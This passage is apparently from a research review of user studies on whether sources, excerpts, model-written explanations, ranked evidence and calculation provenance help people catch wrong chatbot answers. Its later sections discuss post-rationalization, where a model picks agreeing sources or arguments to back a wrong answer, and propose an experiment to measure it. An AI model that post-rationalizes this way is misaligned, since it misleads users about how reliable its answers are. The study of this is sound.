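Participants opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that had them. They rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a source, 24.2% when they ignored the sources, and 19.5% when there were none. Participants who opened a source therefore still accepted most wrong answers, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A relevant page can still be hard to use. To refute the claim about Brazil, for example, a reader has to find two population figures and compare them.

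These rates don't show the effect of clicking, because participants chose when to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already doubted the answer. Nearly half of the overall improvement came from cases in which nobody opened a source. Wrong answers with unopened sources made up three-quarters of the total, and participants rejected them about 5 percentage points more often than answers without sources. The web addresses might have prompted some people to think harder, or the people who ignored sources might have differed in other ways.

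*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit came more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since a credible-looking link should have made wrong answers more convincing too.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so participants could catch the error without a source. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

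### Evidence on the same screen

A system can also show the relevant text beside the answer. When Warren and colleagues interviewed people about chatbots, interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts were easier to check.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support. They took three news articles about protecting threatened animals and had a model extract five facts from each, such as where a study took place. They replaced about 30% of the extracted answers with plausible false ones. In one case, an answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Each of 162 people then judged all 15 answers with one type of support:

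- the full article
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording
- an explanation by a model that the researchers had told to justify the answer

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but it hides a large difference in how many errors they caught. Because about 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of errors caught can be worked out from the reported averages:

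share caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

Acceptance is the share of all answers that people marked as correct. The last three columns below come from this calculation.

| Support | Seconds per judgment | Accuracy | Acceptance | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 3.5 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 2.3 |
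| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | 2% | 3.5 |

With the explanation, people judged each answer almost twice as fast as with the full article, but they missed most of the errors, so each error caught took just as long. People spent the least time per error caught with the three paragraphs, but they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out what was needed to confirm one. The minutes are approximate because the researchers timed only correct judgments.

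People who saw the explanations trusted the original answers more, rating them 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who saw the full article and 4.3 among those who saw the paragraphs. The groups trusted their supporting material about equally. The instructions may have contributed to the higher trust in the answers, because they described the explanation as another AI's check of the answer, when the model had been asked to defend the answer. In some cases, the model still explained why the answer was wrong.

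People were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation when the answer required a list or summary, such as a study's main finding, and their accuracy with the paragraphs fell in between. For simple facts such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three. The aid that lets people catch errors with the least effort may therefore depend on whether a short passage can contain everything needed to judge the claim.

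#### Using or declining an AI's verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking sites, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and got half of them wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the label or do more research.

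Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used the AI's label 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't measure how much that access helped. Choosing to do more research is also a weaker result than finding an error, since people chose it for about a quarter of the correct labels too.

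Participants read less when they had a written explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. Yet the groups used wrong labels at similar rates. Irons and colleagues found a different result, perhaps because the explanations here quoted evidence that readers could open and compare, whereas readers of the explanations about animal conservation had no access to the article.

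#### Putting the decisive sentence first

Even a short set of passages can waste a reader's time if it repeats one fact and leaves out another. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) orders all the available sentences so that a reader can stop reading as early as possible. For example, a reader checking the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City can refute it with two sentences, one naming the band as Forevermore and one saying that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. Another sentence naming the band would add nothing.

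In the version tested with people, GPT-4o chose sentences one at a time, taking into account those it had already chosen. Five people with a computer-science background judged 100 claims using either this ranking or a fixed set of sentences selected by a model.

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
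| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the 20-point difference came from people who couldn't decide from the fixed selection. They couldn't ask for more evidence, while people given the ranked list could keep reading until they had enough. The study therefore tested access to more sentences as well as their order. It was also small, and it counted sentences instead of minutes.

Ranking is hardest when a claim depends on several facts. The researchers scored each list as 1/(1 + extra sentences), where extra sentences are those a reader must read beyond the minimum. GPT-4o averaged 0.94 when one sentence was enough and 0.51 when at least three were needed.

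The same design could do harm if it ranked supporting sentences first. These readers stopped after two or three sentences, so they could miss one that refuted the claim. Alt and colleagues avoid this by ranking sentences according to whether they help settle the claim either way.

### Citing the steps behind a number

When an answer is computed from data, a system can cite the calculation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that records each step of its analysis of visits to an online shop. If it reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their carts, hovering over the number shows how the system selected those users and subtracted the 36% who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who had added an item. An ordinary link to a page that agrees with the answer would not show how the system got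 the number.

Two experiments, with 90 people each, asked participants to rate ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The statements appeared with no explanation, with computer code and its output, or with citations to the steps. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
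|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The large effect of −2.17 may come from colour rather than the citations, because the system also marked the wrong statements and the conflicting steps in red. Testing a group that saw the citations without the red marks would separate the two effects. Showing code, which had no such marking, still lowered the average rating of wrong statements by 1.6 points compared with no explanation. This is better evidence that showing people a calculation helps them notice errors.

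Some of the errors would be hard to catch with a web link. One statement gave 45% as the share of visits by people aged 45 to 70 that came from email, but the analysis had never filtered for that age group, so the figure covered all ages. A reader who checks the list of steps can see that the filter is missing. Automatic marking saves that effort, but false flags become a problem again whenever the system is less reliable than it was in this experiment.

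### Why the results differ

The studies differ most in whether their sources could contradict a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues chose paragraphs by searching with the answer itself, even when it was false, but they searched only the article that the correct answer came from. An article about a study in Scotland has no passage placing that study in Alberta, so the search was unlikely to find support for a false answer.

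In their experiment, Kim and colleagues looked for sources for a wrong answer by asking the search engine Perplexity why that answer was correct. The pages it returned still tended to be accurate, and the researchers chose three at random, whether or not they supported the answer. On the open web, a model may find pages that repeat its mistake, especially if the mistake is common.

People caught about half as many errors with the model-written explanations as with the paragraphs. The explanations were arguments for an answer someone else had already chosen, much like the citations a model adds when it post-rationalizes, so the result shows what can happen when the support agrees with the answer. The comparison isn't exact, because an explanation states a conclusion and a quoted passage may not.

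Showing evidence on the page instead of linking to it probably makes people check more often, since nearly everyone in the fact-checking study opened at least one document. But the tasks also differed, because those participants had to decide whether a claim was ready to publish, while Kim and colleagues asked people trivia questions. Irons and colleagues excluded people who hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, so their results show what happens when people check but are weak evidence of how often they would.

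How often people check sources seems to depend a lot on the task. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people over video as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. These people opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked a source, they reached the right answer in 7 of 11 cases. The samples are small, and many participants had asked for the sources themselves, but people may check much more when they know someone is watching than when they are alone.

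### Wrong memories with agreeing sources

None of these experiments tested what happens when a model's wrong answer from memory is paired with real sources chosen because they agree with it. This case, the third row of the invented example, is where post-rationalization could do the most damage. According to the fact-checking study, evidence picked to push a conclusion could be highly persuasive, particularly when documents are long, but the study did not test this.

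Researchers could start by asking a model questions without documents and keeping a mixture of right and wrong answers, with perhaps one in ten wrong. They would run the same web search for every answer, then randomly assign readers to one of three groups:

- no sources
- sources chosen because they agree with the answer
- sources drawn at random from the same search results

Readers in every group would be allowed to search the web, so the experiment would show whether sources replace checks that people would otherwise have made. The researchers would record every check, how long it took and whether the reader then rejected the answer. They would have to choose agreeing sources for right answers too, so that readers couldn't identify the wrong answers just by seeing that the sources agreed.

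The experiment would need many readers because few answers would be both wrong and checked. With 600 people judging 20 answers each, there would be 400 wrong answers per group. If people checked 10% of them, each group would have only about 40 checked errors. That is enough to distinguish an 80% chance that a check exposes an error from a 30% chance, but not from a 70% chance. Requiring a random half of readers to open a source would give a better estimate of that chance, while the other half would show how often people check by choice.

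The researchers would also need to count how many of the model's wrong answers have an agreeing source available. In the earlier example of a search that returns ten passages, at least one passage agreed with a false answer 65% of the time. Suppose readers catch 10% of the errors they check when the source agrees and 80% when it doesn't. They would then catch about 35% overall. If only one wrong answer in ten had an agreeing source available, they would catch 73%, and choosing sources for agreement would do little to hide errors.
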